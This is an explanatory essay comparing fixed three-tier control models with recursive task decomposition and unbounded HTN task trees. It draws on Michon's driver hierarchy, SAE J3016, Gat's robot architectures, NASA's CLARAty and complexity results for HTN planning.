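# Recursive task decomposition and fixed three-tier models of control

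## The three tiers of driving and the idea of a task tree

Recursive task decomposition splits a large task into subtasks, splits those in turn, and stops when the pieces are small enough to carry out directly. Planning programs have worked this way since the 1970s, and many of today's AI agents do too. These agents are programs built on large language models that take a goal in plain words and pursue it with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. The number of splits isn't fixed, so one part of a job may need one split and another may need nine.

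Psychologists and engineers commonly divide driving into three tiers, strategic, tactical and operational, and the best-known standard for automated cars is based on that division. People who want to grade the autonomy of AI agents often model their scales on this standard, but three tiers may be a poor fit for a system whose tasks nest to any depth.

### Michon's three tiers

The usual source for the division is the Dutch psychologist John Michon, who set it out in 1985 in a review of models of driver behaviour. In *Traffic and Safety*, a selection of writings on his website, Michon recalls wanting to describe road users' perceptual, operational and tactical skills in one coherent model. He gave each tier a time constant, a rough figure for how long its decisions take.

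The evening before a flight, a driver decides to go to the airport by car, leave at five and use the motorway. These choices are strategic because they concern the whole trip. Michon gives their time constant as "long", which means minutes, hours or sometimes days. On the motorway, the driver comes up behind a lorry, judges the gap in the next lane and pulls out. This is tactical work, which Michon called manoeuvring, and it takes seconds. Throughout the drive, the driver also makes small steering corrections to stay in lane, mostly without noticing. These corrections are operational, or what Michon called "control", and their time constant is in milliseconds.

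Each tier constrains the one below. A driver who is late for the flight will accept a smaller gap, and the choice to overtake determines which way the hands turn the wheel. Lower tiers also affect higher ones. If the motorway is blocked, skilful manoeuvring won't help and the driver has to choose another route.

The time constants are only orders of magnitude, so even in driving, a task's duration does not always determine its tier. Sounding the horn takes well under a second, yet the driving standard counts it as tactical because it is a way of dealing with other traffic rather than of holding the car on course. Other driver models have two tiers, or four or more, but the standard uses the three-tier version.

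### What the driving standard takes from Michon

That standard is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace and vehicle industries, wrote it with ISO, the international standards organisation.

Its central term is the dynamic driving task, which covers all the operational and tactical functions that a person or system must perform in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. SAE International lists six subtasks and labels each by tier. Steering and controlling speed are operational, while planning manoeuvres and making the car noticeable with lights, horn and signals are tactical. The other two, watching the road for objects and events and responding to them, have both labels. Noticing a child at the kerb, for example, can lead to reflexive braking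 or a considered change of lane, and SAE set no fixed boundary on the continuum between them.

The list does not include strategic functions. SAE leaves decisions about whether, when and where to travel, and by which route, to the user, even when navigation software does part of the work. The exclusion also applies to robotaxis, since a company may automate the timing, routes and even destinations of its driverless fleet without changing each car's dynamic driving task.

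J3016 is famous for its six levels of driving automation, which are easy to confuse with the tiers. A tier is a part of the driving task. An automation level specifies which parts of the dynamic driving task the system performs while a given feature is switched on, which parts the human performs, and who provides the fallback. Fallback is the response when something fails or when the car leaves the conditions the feature is designed for.

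| Automation level | Name in the 2021 edition | Tiers the system covers | What is left to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | None | The whole dynamic driving task |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Part of the operational tier: steering or speed | Everything else, and supervision |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Operational: steering and speed | Most watching and responding, and supervision |
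| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Operational and tactical, under set conditions | Taking over when the system asks |
| 4 | High driving automation | Operational and tactical, under set conditions | No fallback duty |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Operational and tactical, wherever a typically skilled human can drive | No fallback duty |

In the third column, Levels 3, 4 and 5 all cover the same two tiers. Levels 3 and 4 differ in their fallback: a Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it signals for help and then relies on a person, while a Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a safe stop by itself. Levels 4 and 5 differ in the range of roads and conditions they cover. The number of tiers a system covers therefore does not identify its level. No level adds the strategic tier, so a car at Level 3 has not "reached the third tier".

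SAE International calls the levels nominal, meaning that the numbers are names and do not rank features by merit or sophistication, and it rules out fractions such as 2.5. Each level applies to a feature rather than a whole car, so one vehicle may offer cruise control at Level 1, a motorway assistant at Level 2 and automated valet parking at Level 4, which the driver uses one after another. A feature's design determines its level, regardless of how the driver behaves on a particular trip. A driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the driver's role but is neglecting it.

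Nimonik, a reseller of standards, lists a newer edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), dated 20 September 2026, as current. This edition replaces the short names of the levels with longer descriptions. For instance, "partial driving automation" becomes driver support for steering and speed under continual supervision by the driver. The new wording makes it clearer that a level is a division of labour. The scope is still based on the dynamic driving task and the roles of user and system. Nimonik's listing does not include the six subtasks, so it is unclear whether SAE has changed them. The definition and tier tags described above are from the April 2021 edition.

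SAE's 2021 text shows the driving task as a set of nested loops, with the strategic functions outermost, in a drawing captioned as a "schematic (not a control diagram)" view. This distinction matters more for AI agents than for cars. A control diagram would specify which component sends which signal to which other component, while the loops only sort the things a driver does. A manufacturer can therefore build a Level 4 car with three software modules, thirty, or one large neural network without contradicting the drawing.

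### Task trees, agent trees and depth

A task tree records how a task is split into subtasks. The whole task is the root, its subtasks are on the level below, and those can have subtasks of their own. A compound task is one that an agent or planner must split before anyone can carry it out. A primitive task is one that an agent carries out directly, so every branch of a finished tree ends in one.

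Depth is the number of steps down from the root. The root has depth 0, and every subtask lies one step deeper than the task it came from:

depth(root) = 0, and depth(subtask) = depth(parent) + 1.

The depth of a tree is the depth of its deepest task. Some authors start counting at 1 instead of 0, so their figure for the same tree is one higher.

The depth of a task tree depends on the agent's tools as well as the task. For an agent with a file-editing tool, changing one line in a file is a primitive task. The computer executes many instructions to make the change, but the agent doesn't plan or see them. If the agent could only send raw keystrokes, the same edit would be a compound task, and the tree would be deeper. Comparisons of depth between systems with different tools therefore need some care.

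For example, a company might ask an AI agent to move its web shop to a new payment provider. The agent splits the job into telling the customers, moving their stored data and rebuilding the checkout. Telling the customers takes one email to all of them, which the agent can send directly. Moving the data includes simply copying the customer records from one database to another. Rebuilding the checkout is more involved. One of its subtasks is to carry over the currencies that the shop accepts, but one currency causes trouble with the new provider, so somebody must decide what to do about it. The decision is to drop the currency, which includes editing the file that lists accepted currencies.

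| Task | Depth | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Move the web shop to the new payment provider | 0 | Three days |
| Email all customers about the change (irreversible) | 1 | Seconds |
| Copy the customer records (routine) | 2 | Six hours |
| Decide to drop support for one currency (made by a subagent) | 3 | Minutes |
| Edit one file | 4 | Seconds |

Within a single branch, durations shrink with depth, because a parent task lasts until its subtasks are finished. Settling the currency question takes minutes, and the edit inside it takes seconds. This order does not hold between branches. The email is one step below the root and takes seconds, while the copy is deeper and runs for six hours. The email is also the only item in the table that cannot be undone, whereas the copy needs hardly any judgement, because if it fails, the agent deletes the result and starts again. For Michon's driver, tasks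 with a broader scope mostly last longer and sit higher in the hierarchy, but this is not the case in the web shop.

The word "subagent" in the table refers to a different tree, the agent tree, which records which agent started which. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to hand over part of its task, usually with a fresh context, without its parent's history. Suppose the lead agent sends the email and copies the records itself, and starts one subagent to rebuild the checkout. The subagent works through the currencies, the decision and the file edit alone. The task tree then has a depth of 4, while the agent tree has a depth of 1 because its only subagent is directly below the lead agent.

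The task tree and the agent tree can differ a great deal. The task tree shows how finely the work was divided. The agent tree is needed to work out who held the information when the currency was dropped, because the subagent may never have learned that a tenth of the shop's customers pay in that currency. A limit on how deep subagents may nest restricts only the agent tree, so an agent at the limit can still split its own task further.

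These numbers are unrelated to SAE's automation levels, so the file edit at depth 4 is not at automation level 4. Similarly, the rows of a three-row tree do not necessarily correspond to the strategic, tactical and operational tiers.

### Three tiers as a label and as a design rule

"Imposing" three tiers on such a system can mean two things, and arguments go wrong when people switch from one meaning to the other.

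Applying the three tiers to a task tree can mean labelling its tasks. After the agents finish their work, an auditor reads the log and marks each task as strategic, tactical or operational. A tier assignment is a rule that gives every task in a tree one of these three labels. The auditor might base the rule on depth, duration or how much is at stake, and these can give different answers. In the web shop example, the email is operational by duration but looks strategic by its consequences. The choice of rule doesn't affect how the shop moves to its new provider, but a bad label misleads people who read it.

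It can also mean a design rule that limits what a developer may build. The rule might allow exactly three kinds of component, one to set goals, one to plan steps and one to act, with a single handover between each and the next. The web-shop tree can then go no deeper than 2, which leaves no place for the currency decision at depth 3. Either the planning component makes that decision in advance, or the acting component makes it while carrying out what the design treats as a primitive task. Used this way, the tiers affect what happens and possibly who knows about it.

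Evidence that three tiers are a good way to classify tasks is not evidence that they are a good rule for designing systems. A classification is good if different people who apply it reach the same answer and learn something they wanted to know, such as which tasks deserve a human's attention. A design rule is good if systems built under it do the job better, more cheaply or more safely than systems built without it. Three labels could describe a deeply nested system quite well even though nobody should build that system from three components. A three-component system might also work admirably even if an auditor struggled to say which tier half of its tasks belonged to.

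J3016 supports using the three tiers only as labels, and only for driving. SAE International describes the text as descriptive, not normative, and states that it imposes no requirements on driving automation systems. It also notes that "strategic", "tactical" and "operational" may have other meanings in other contexts. A developer who cites the standard as a reason to give an AI agent three layers is therefore relying on a claim that SAE deliberately avoided making.

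## Why three tiers, and not two, four or more

Three tiers could be a fact about control or a convention that suited driver research. If steering any machine through the world takes three kinds of control, there is some reason to look for the same three in an AI agent. That reason is much weaker if researchers could just as well have chosen two tiers or five. Two arguments support the view that control itself has three tiers, one about how fast things change on the road and one about what a robot has to store.

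### Three time scales

Michon's time constants suggest an argument in four steps:

1. A driver controls things that change at three speeds: the car's position in its lane, the traffic around it and the trip.
2. Each needs decisions at a matching pace. A driver who corrected the steering once a minute would leave the road, and one who reconsidered the route ten times a second would have no attention left for anything else.
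3. The three speeds are far apart. While steering, the driver can treat the choice of lane as settled, and while changing lanes, the route.
4. Driving therefore has three tiers.

Step 2 is hard to dispute, but step 1 picks three speeds from a range that includes timescales longer than the trip. The textbook chapter *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control* points out that people react in fractions of a second but may plan decades ahead, as when a student takes a course to prepare for a career. A three-hour drive is about 100,000 times as long as a tenth of a second, and a decade is about 30,000 times as long as the drive. The trip is therefore somewhere near the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, and its duration gives no reason to treat it as the top tier.

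In the 1990s the Finnish traffic psychologist Esko Keskinen added a fourth tier to the driving model, above the trip, for a person's goals in life and skills for living. He added it because a young driver who handles the car well and plans the route sensibly may still speed at night to impress friends, and more training in the lower three tiers won't change that. The European road-safety project GADGET based its driver-education framework on the four-tier model. Keskinen and colleagues later added a fifth tier for the driver's culture and social surroundings.

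Other psychologists use only two levels. In *Hierarchical Control and Driving*, Medeiros-Ward, Cooper and Strayer (2013) varied the predictability of driving, by adding gusts of wind, and the load from a second task. Less predictable driving demanded more attention. They explain their results with two levels of control: practised routines, and the attention that a driver brings in when routines aren't enough. The experiment was about moment-to-moment control, so it isn't evidence against a separate tier for planning the trip. But it shows that a psychologist may have good reason to separate attended from unattended control, a division that matches neither of the boundaries between Michon's three tiers.

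Step 3 is the weakest. Overtaking a lorry requires a decision to pull out and a path into the next lane. A self-driving car may recalculate that path several times a second, which is more often than it revisits the decision but less often than it adjusts the steering. Engineers therefore often give the path its own layer, making four in total: route, manoeuvre, path and steering. A design that plans the speed along the path separately has five.

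The number of tiers sometimes depends on what one counts. *Modeling Driver Behavior with Different Degrees of Automation*, by Boer and Hoedemaeker, describes its driver model as a three-layer structure of decision makers. The model has more than three layers if one also counts the layers of mental models between them, through which the decision makers communicate.

The time scales support an order in which slow decisions set the terms for fast ones, but they give much weaker support for dividing that order into exactly three tiers.

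### More than a thousand driving tasks

Researchers who list everything a driver does end up with trees much deeper than three tiers might suggest. The classic list is *Driver Education Task Analysis* (1970), which McKnight and Adams wrote for the US Department of Transportation to improve driving courses. They examined about 1,000 features of drivers, cars, roads, traffic and weather, singly and in combination, and worked out what each required of the driver. For example, a snow-covered hill calls for different behaviours from those required by a hill or snow alone. They identified more than 1,500 behaviours.

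McKnight and Adams then sorted these under headings. Driving splits into on-road and off-road behaviour. On-road behaviour splits into basic control, general driving and responses to situations, and the responses split again by whether they are caused by traffic, the roadway, the environment or the car. These headings contain tasks, and the tasks contain single behaviours. With driving as the root, a response to traffic is at depth 5. The actual depth can be greater, because once they had analysed a task such as stopping, they could list it as a component of another task without repeating the analysis.

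They meant the arrangement to help people look things up, though, and it was not "in any way intended to reflect the inherent structure of driving behavior". They could have sorted by the driver's response or by mental process, but they chose to sort by situation, partly because that required the least reworking of their data. They also doubted that driving has a clear hierarchy, because although passing another car has parts, dimming the headlights for an oncoming car is a response to one isolated situation.

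McKnight and Adams had driving instructors, enforcement officers and other traffic-safety specialists rank the behaviours by how critical they were, with four or five rankings for each behaviour. They did not infer a behaviour's importance from its place under the headings.

Three decades later, Walker, Stanton and Young (2001), in *Hierarchical task analysis of driving*, observed that this was still the only exhaustive task analysis of driving quoted in the research literature, and that its purpose limited its use for research. They used hierarchical task analysis, in which an analyst keeps splitting goals into subgoals until the analysis is detailed enough for its purpose. Their later, full analysis has more than 1,600 tasks at the bottom level alone.

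A count like this sets a minimum depth, though not the exact depth, once the maximum number of subtasks per task is known. If that maximum is *b*, a tree of depth *d* has at most *b*^*d* tasks at the bottom. Forty tasks with forty subtasks each would give 1,600 at depth 2, but few analysts would want to read a list of forty. With at most six subtasks per task, depth 4 allows only 6⁴ = 1,296, so at least one branch must reach depth 5.

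None of this refutes a three-way division, since one tier can cover tasks at several depths. But it matters whether analysts put the same tasks in the same tier, and they don't always. *A hierarchical task analysis of commercial distribution driving in the UK* (Bedinger, Walker and colleagues, 2015) adapted the car analysis to lorries. Its tree fills more than 70 pages and has nine sub-goals directly below the root. Five cover work around the driving, such as loading cargo, and the other four are basic vehicle control, operational driving, tactical driving and strategic driving.

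The familiar tier names cover different tasks here. Steering and braking, which Michon places in the operational tier, come under basic vehicle control. "Operational" covers following other vehicles and approaching junctions, while "strategic" includes listening for hazards and having the right attitude. SAE International, by contrast, never classifies watching the road as strategic. Two analysts may therefore both report three tiers but disagree about which tier a task belongs to.

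### Gat's argument from what a robot stores

Robot builders arrived at three tiers by a different route, which Gat (1998) traces and defends in *On Three-Layer Architectures*. Erann Gat worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds planetary rovers.

Until about 1985, the standard robot controller built a model of the world from sensor readings, made a plan and then carried it out. Planning was slow, so the world could change before the plan was ready. One unexpected result could also leave the robot carrying out the remaining steps in the wrong circumstances. Gat describes researchers chasing their robots to press the emergency stop. In 1986 Rodney Brooks proposed an alternative called subsumption, which came to mean layers of simple reactions without plans. These robots moved quickly around obstacles, but a robot that stores nothing depends entirely on its sensors, and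 sonar can miss a smooth wall when the echo bounces away at an angle. If the robot remembered detecting the wall earlier, it could infer that the wall is probably still there.

Gat argues that a program should store no more information than its job requires, because stored information can go out of date. Some jobs need no stored information, some need a memory of what has happened, and some need a prediction of what will happen. Gat therefore sorts a robot's programs into three components by their internal state, meaning the information they keep from one moment to the next. The table shows how this worked on Alfred, a small wheeled robot that Gat describes in detail.

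| Component | What it stores | Example from Alfred |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Almost nothing | Slowing down near obstacles |
| Sequencer | Memories of the past | Keeping track of which door to try next |
| Deliberator | Predictions about the future | Planning a path through a maze |

The argument also assumes that each component makes the next one's job easier. The sequencer can choose "follow the wall" without dealing with motors and sonar, and the deliberator can plan a route without working out what to do when a door is shut. Alfred's record supports this. At a 1993 robot contest, it was the only entrant to finish an event that involved finding a coffeepot in a maze and delivering it. One person wrote all the contest code in three days, and Gat calls the planning part trivial.

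Gat also points out that at least three groups reached this design more or less independently at about the same time. Their agreement is weaker evidence for a natural division than it would otherwise be, because Gat's own history shows that some of it may come from a shared source. The earliest description of the three layers is in James Firby's 1989 thesis. Gat built a sequencer on Firby's system, reactive action packages, and a second group later adopted the same system.

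The classification also has no separate component for information about the present. Gat writes that stored information can concern the past, the present or the future, and gives a model of the surrounding world as the example for the present. Of the three components, one stores no information, one stores information about the past, and one about the future. Gat concedes that the architecture largely ignores world modelling, as well as learning and sensor processing.

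In practice, Gat separates the tiers by speed as well as by stored information. The controller must respond within a guaranteed time, the sequencer is fairly fast but has no guarantee, and the deliberator is slow relative to how quickly the surroundings change. Gat accepts that a fast enough planner could sit inside the controller, and objects only that nobody could build one for realistic environments. The boundary therefore depends partly on the computers and algorithms of the 1990s. Gat acknowledges this and says the guidelines come from experience with robots, not from theory.

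The two arguments for three tiers also support each other less than the matching number suggests, because they can place the same task in different tiers. For example, a driver who judges whether a gap will still be open in three seconds is making a prediction. That judgement belongs with the deliberator, the top component, if tasks are sorted by stored information, but it is tactical and belongs in the middle tier if they are sorted by Michon's time scales.

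### NASA's two layers

In 2001, researchers at Gat's own laboratory proposed dropping the third layer. *The CLARAty architecture for robotic autonomy*, by Volpe, Nesnas and colleagues, presents CLARAty, a software architecture for planetary rovers, as a way to make robot software more modular while tying decisions and control more closely together.

In *Decision-Making in a Robotic Architecture for Autonomy*, Estlin, Volpe and colleagues explain what they thought was wrong with three tiers. Each tier has its own model of the robot, so engineers have to maintain much of the same information several times. Each tier is also tied to one level of detail. The planner handles broad activities and the executive, their name for the middle tier, handles narrower ones, even when the planner would be better suited to a narrow one. Finally, planners had become faster, and planners and executives had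 each taken on some of the other's abilities, so the line between them was fading.

CLARAty has a Decision Layer, which plans and oversees the work, and a Functional Layer, which runs the hardware. Granularity, or fineness of detail, is a separate dimension that runs through both layers. A command to move, for example, can go to a single motor, an arm, a whole rover or a team of rovers. In *CLARAty and Challenges of Developing Interoperable Robotic Software*, Nesnas, Wright and colleagues (2003) object that conventional three-level designs put intelligence and granularity on one axis, so broader tasks go to more intelligent components. CLARAty separates the two, which leaves room for intelligent behaviour at very low levels.

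Moving a rover's arm, for example, is a small action, but it uses battery power the rover may need later in the day. A planner that works only with broad activities has to assume the worst case and leave power unused. In CLARAty, the planner can query the Functional Layer for the power the movement will take. The designers applied similar reasoning to a rover that strays off course. If it can still finish the drive at roughly the expected time, the executive handles the problem. The planner steps in only if other activities have to be rescheduled. The choice between them depends on how the problem affects the rest of the plan, not on the size of the activity.

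This is a good objection to tying the two dimensions together, but it doesn't prove that two is the right number of layers. The Decision Layer still contained a planner and an executive, and in the first version each kept its own representation of the plan. The planner, the executive and the Functional Layer could therefore be counted as three layers. Estlin and colleagues also acknowledge a strong correlation between the granularity of a robot's parts and the time scale of its activities. Larger parts tend to have longer activities, which is why a single axis often works.

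### In defence of three

Most builders of autonomous space systems, in Europe and at NASA, have chosen three layers. GMV's *European Robotic Goal-Oriented Autonomous Controller (ERGO)*, a document on control software for space robots, explains that three layers represent a typical spacecraft's hierarchy of tasks well. They also avoid the heavy computation and difficult integration of designs with many interacting agents. Because these engineers had expensive hardware to lose, their choice is some evidence that three layers are useful, but it is poor evidence that nature has three kinds of control.

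Three tiers might be useful because a robot needs one component fast enough to avoid a wall and another slow enough to think ahead, and the two work at such different speeds that a third has to connect them. Gat describes the sequencer's original role this way. More layers are possible, but each one adds another interface and probably another model of the robot to maintain, which was the CLARAty team's first complaint. On this view, the difference between two layers and three is fairly minor, because it depends only on whether the connecting part counts as a layer. *Cross paradigm analysis of autonomous agent architecture*, a survey, treats two- and three-layer designs as a single family.

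### Task trees inside the middle layer

This defence concerns how many kinds of component a robot has, but leaves open how many times a task can split inside one of them. The executive in CLARAty's Decision Layer was TDL (Task Description Language), which its designers meant to mediate between a planner and low-level control, the job of the middle layer. According to Estlin and colleagues, TDL breaks abstract tasks down into commands and represents the result as a "task tree". Their description does not fix the number of levels. TDL is an extension of C++, in which a routine can call other routines or itself.

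Firby's reactive action packages also split tasks recursively. Each package lists alternative ways to carry out a task, and a step can be another task with its own package. The splitting stops at actions the controller can perform.

Gat's rules allow this. The sequencer must not run computations that are slow relative to changes in the environment, which usually rules out searching through options and projecting into the future. But Gat does not limit how deeply the sequencer's tasks can nest, or restrict which algorithms the deliberator uses.

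Even Alfred's coffee delivery involved four levels of tasks, although the robot had only three layers. To deliver the coffee (depth 0), it had to work out where it was (depth 1), which meant locating a wall (depth 2). To check that it had found a wall and not an obstacle, it tried to follow the suspected wall for two metres (depth 3). A three-component design limits the depth of the task tree only if it also forbids components from splitting a task more than once, and Gat's architecture has no such rule.

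## Hierarchical task networks: planning with no set number of levels

Firby's and Gat's robots split tasks in program code while they were running. Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning splits tasks before the robot acts and defines each step exactly. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Georgievski and Aiello, 2014) traces the idea to NOAH, a planner from 1975. Researchers have since proved many results about HTN planning, including what a planner can and can't compute when tasks can be split to any depth.

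### The four parts of a planning problem

An HTN planning problem consists of:

- an initial state, which lists the facts that are true at the start (any fact not on the list counts as false);
- one or more initial tasks, with any constraints on their order;
- a set of actions, one for each primitive task, with preconditions that must hold beforehand and effects on the facts;
- a set of methods, each of which gives a compound task, the conditions under which the method applies, and the subtasks that replace the task.

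A task network is a collection of tasks together with the constraints on them. The initial tasks form one network, and the subtasks in each method form another.

An action's effects come as two lists, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. If *s* is the set of facts that hold before action *a*, the set that holds afterwards is

*s*′ = (*s* \ delete(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

*ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025) uses parcel transport as its example. A parcel can be loaded onto a truck only if both are in the same place. After loading, the parcel is on the truck and no longer at that place. One method for moving a parcel across a city applies if a truck is already where the parcel is. The method's subtasks are to load the truck, drive it and unload it.

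A solution is a sequence of actions that the planner can derive from the initial tasks by using the methods, and in which each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes. In classical planning, an older approach, any executable sequence that reaches a goal state is a solution. Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994), in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*, illustrate the difference with a house. Buying a house achieves the goal of having one, but it doesn't carry out the task of building one. A round trip to New York is also awkward to express as a goal, because the traveller ends up where they started.

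### One split, then the whole loop

The simplest HTN planners keep their tasks in a list and always work on the first. Suppose the list is

[take the parcel to the airport, fly it to the other city, take it to the address].

The first task is compound. A truck is standing next to the parcel, so the method for moving a parcel across a city applies. The planner takes the task off the list and puts the method's subtasks in its place:

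[load the truck, drive to the airport, unload the truck, fly the parcel to the other city, take it to the address].

That is one decomposition step. In general, if a method replaces task *t* with subtasks *u*₁ to *u*ₖ, the list changes from [*t*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ] to [*u*₁, …, *u*ₖ, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ]. The facts stay the same because the planner has only described part of the work in more detail.

The planner starts with an empty plan and repeats the following steps:

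1. If the list is empty, return the plan.
2. If the first task is primitive and its preconditions hold, update the facts, add the action to the end of the plan and take the task off the list. If the preconditions don't hold, this attempt has failed.
3. If the first task is compound, replace it by using a method that applies. If no method applies, this attempt has failed.
4. After a failure, go back to the latest choice of method and try another. If no choices are left, report failure.

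SHOP, a planner from 1999, works like this, and so do many of its successors. Erol and colleagues describe a more general procedure, in which some tasks have no fixed order. The planner may then split any compound task in the network. Whatever had to come before the original task must now come before all its subtasks, but a task with no fixed order relative to the original can be done between those subtasks.

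Neither procedure keeps a count of levels. The planner stops splitting when only primitive tasks remain, however many steps that takes.

### Methods as grammar rules

Erol and colleagues show that methods can serve as grammar rules. In English, a noun phrase may contain another noun phrase, as in "the dog that chased the cat that stole the fish", and no rule limits how many clauses a speaker can add. In an HTN, primitive tasks correspond to words, compound tasks to phrases, and methods to the rules for building phrases. A task tree is much like a sentence diagram, except that the planner must also check that the actions can be carried out in order.

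A compound task may appear among its own subtasks, directly or several splits further down. Each time the planner uses such a method, the tree can grow deeper. For the splitting to end, the task needs a second method that doesn't lead back to it.

This kind of nesting can enforce constraints that a flat list cannot. Suppose a method for a dive has three subtasks: descend one stage, repeat the whole task, and ascend one stage. Another method ends the recursion at the bottom. Every finished plan then has exactly as many ascents as descents, however many there are. A classical planner with a fixed, finite set of facts can't enforce this for every number of descents, because it can't store an unlimited count. Erol and colleagues use this kind of difference to prove that HTN planning is strictly more expressive than classical planning.

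### Eight parcels and three depths

Suppose a courier has eight parcels to deliver, and delivering one parcel is a primitive task. A planner's library is its set of methods, and at least three libraries would work for this job.

The one-at-a-time library has a method that delivers one parcel and then repeats the task "deliver the remaining parcels". When none remain, another method replaces the task with nothing. The whole job is the root, at depth 0. The first delivery is at depth 1, next to the task of delivering the other seven parcels. That task contains the second delivery, at depth 2, and so on until the eighth delivery, at depth 8.

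The halving library splits a pile into two piles as equal in size as possible. The piles of four are at depth 1, the piles of two at depth 2 and the single parcels at depth 3. A last method turns each single-parcel pile into a delivery, so all eight deliveries are at depth 4.

The fixed library has one method, for exactly eight parcels, with the eight deliveries as its subtasks. They are all at depth 1.

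| Library | Depth of the deliveries, 8 parcels | Deepest delivery, 1,000 parcels |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1 to 8 | 1,000 |
| Halving | 4 | 11 |
| Fixed | 1 | No method applies |

The courier can make the same eight deliveries in the same order with all three libraries. Depth therefore depends on the library as well as the task, and a depth of 8 for the last delivery isn't enough to show whether the job was intricate or just repetitive.

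Depth still isn't arbitrary, because a finite library can't keep it low for every job. As with the lists of driving tasks, the number of subtasks per task sets a minimum depth. If no method has more than *b* subtasks, *n* parcels need a depth of at least log_*b*(*n*). Any finite library that can handle every number of parcels must therefore allow trees of unlimited depth. This includes the halving library, although its trees deepen slowly as the number of parcels grows.

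Libraries are also not always interchangeable, because the methods help determine which plans count as solutions. Erol and colleagues give the example of a traveller without a driving licence. A classical planner might propose that the traveller learn to drive in order to get to New York. An HTN library can rule this out by allowing the driving method only for people who already have a licence. *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2019) says that researchers used to see the hierarchy almost exclusively as advice to speed up the planner, but now also use it to specify the problem itself. The paper argues that all planners in a competition must use the same methods, because the contest would otherwise measure the ingenuity of whoever wrote them. Comparisons of depth should use the same methods for the same reason.

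### Can a planner tell whether a plan exists?

The basic theoretical question about a planning problem is plan existence, or whether the problem has any solution. This question is decidable if some program always finishes with the correct answer, whatever the problem. Erol and colleagues proved that plan existence is undecidable for HTN planning in general. A program can try everything it can derive in one split, then in two, then in three, and it will eventually find a plan if there is one. If there is none, the search may never end, and no program can avoid this in every case.

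In classical planning, the question is decidable because the number of possible states is finite. If a plan returns to an earlier state, the planner can cut out the detour, which leaves only finitely many plans to check. This argument does not apply to HTN planning, where a task such as a round trip may require the detour.

In the proof, Erol and colleagues turn the rules of two grammars into methods and give the planner one starting task for each grammar, in no fixed order. The preconditions force actions from the two tasks to alternate. After an action from one grammar writes a letter, the other grammar must supply an action for the same letter. A plan therefore exists exactly when both grammars can produce the same string, and the question of whether they can was already known to be undecidable. The result holds even if the problem has no variables and every method has at most two subtasks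 in a fixed order.

The construction needs tasks that can nest without limit and also tasks that can interleave. Without either of these, plan existence becomes decidable.

To rule out unlimited nesting, Erol and colleagues require each task to have a whole number from 0 to some maximum *k*. Primitive tasks get 0, and every compound task gets a higher number than any of its subtasks. No branch can then be longer than *k*, so the planner has only finitely many trees to check. They mention manufacturing as an area where this works, because a factory first makes the components and then combines them into the product.

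Excluding interleaving requires every task network to be totally ordered, meaning that its tasks have one fixed sequence. Depth can still be unlimited, but the planner can fill in a table instead of following every branch. For each task and each pair of states, the table records whether the task can take the world from one state to the other. Ten true-or-false facts give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, so a table for 20 tasks has 20 × 1,024 × 1,024 entries, or about 21 million. The table is larger if some facts must stay true while a task is carried out, but it remains finite.

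How long this takes depends partly on whether the problem has variables. Variables let one task cover driving any van to any place, so the problem doesn't need separate tasks for "drive van 1 to the depot" and "drive van 2 to the depot". Erol and colleagues showed that totally ordered problems without variables can be solved in exponential time. In *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning*, Alford, Bercher and Aha (2015) proved that these problems are also as hard as any that a computer can solve in exponential time, which makes them EXPTIME-complete. This means that no algorithm can avoid exponential time in the worst case.

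Alford and colleagues also compared different kinds of recursion. For problems without variables, the results are:

| Where a task may contain itself | All tasks in a fixed sequence | Some order left open |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Only through the last subtask | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Anywhere | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |

PSPACE covers problems that can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the problem, while EXPSPACE allows exponential memory. NEXPTIME covers problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Broadly, the problems get harder towards the bottom and the right of the table.

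In the one-at-a-time parcel library, a task recurs only as its own last subtask. The planner finishes each delivery before it splits the rest of the job, so its list never holds more than two tasks. The library's trees can be arbitrarily deep, but when the subtasks have a fixed order, it belongs to the same complexity class as a library with no recursion. Unlimited depth alone therefore does not make planning harder, and having to keep track of several unfinished branches at once matters much more.

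### Libraries with a fixed maximum depth

HTN planning in general sets no number of levels, but a particular library may. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Brand, Ganian and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure of maximum depth. A network that contains only primitive tasks has depth 0. Any other network's depth is one more than the greatest depth among the networks that can result from splitting all its compound tasks once. If the methods are cyclic, so that a task can reappear below itself, the depth is infinite.

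By this measure, which depends on the methods and not on how many parcels are waiting, the fixed parcel library has depth 1. The one-at-a-time library has infinite depth because its methods set no limit, although every finished plan still has a finite tree. The eight-parcel job, for example, ends at depth 8.

A library without cycles always has a finite maximum depth. If it also has no variables, its depth can't exceed the number of compound tasks it defines, because none of them can occur twice on one branch. This counts against the claim that recursive splitting has no set number of levels, because a manufacturer with a stable product range can work out the greatest depth in advance and design around it. But that depth depends on the products, and a new component with parts of its own may raise it.

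Jobs can also be large when the maximum depth is fixed. Alford and colleagues describe a library in which each compound task consists of two copies of the one below it. With 20 such tasks, the tree has depth 20 and more than a million actions at the bottom. But the number of repetitions is fixed in advance, so the library can't adapt to a pile of unknown size.

Limiting depth alone does not necessarily make planning fast either. Brand and colleagues consider problems that are easy once all their tasks are primitive. These stay solvable in polynomial time if three quantities have constant limits: the depth, the number of compound tasks at the start and the number of subtasks per method. If any one of the three has no limit, deciding whether a plan exists becomes NP-hard, which makes a fast general algorithm very unlikely.

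### Searching to a chosen depth

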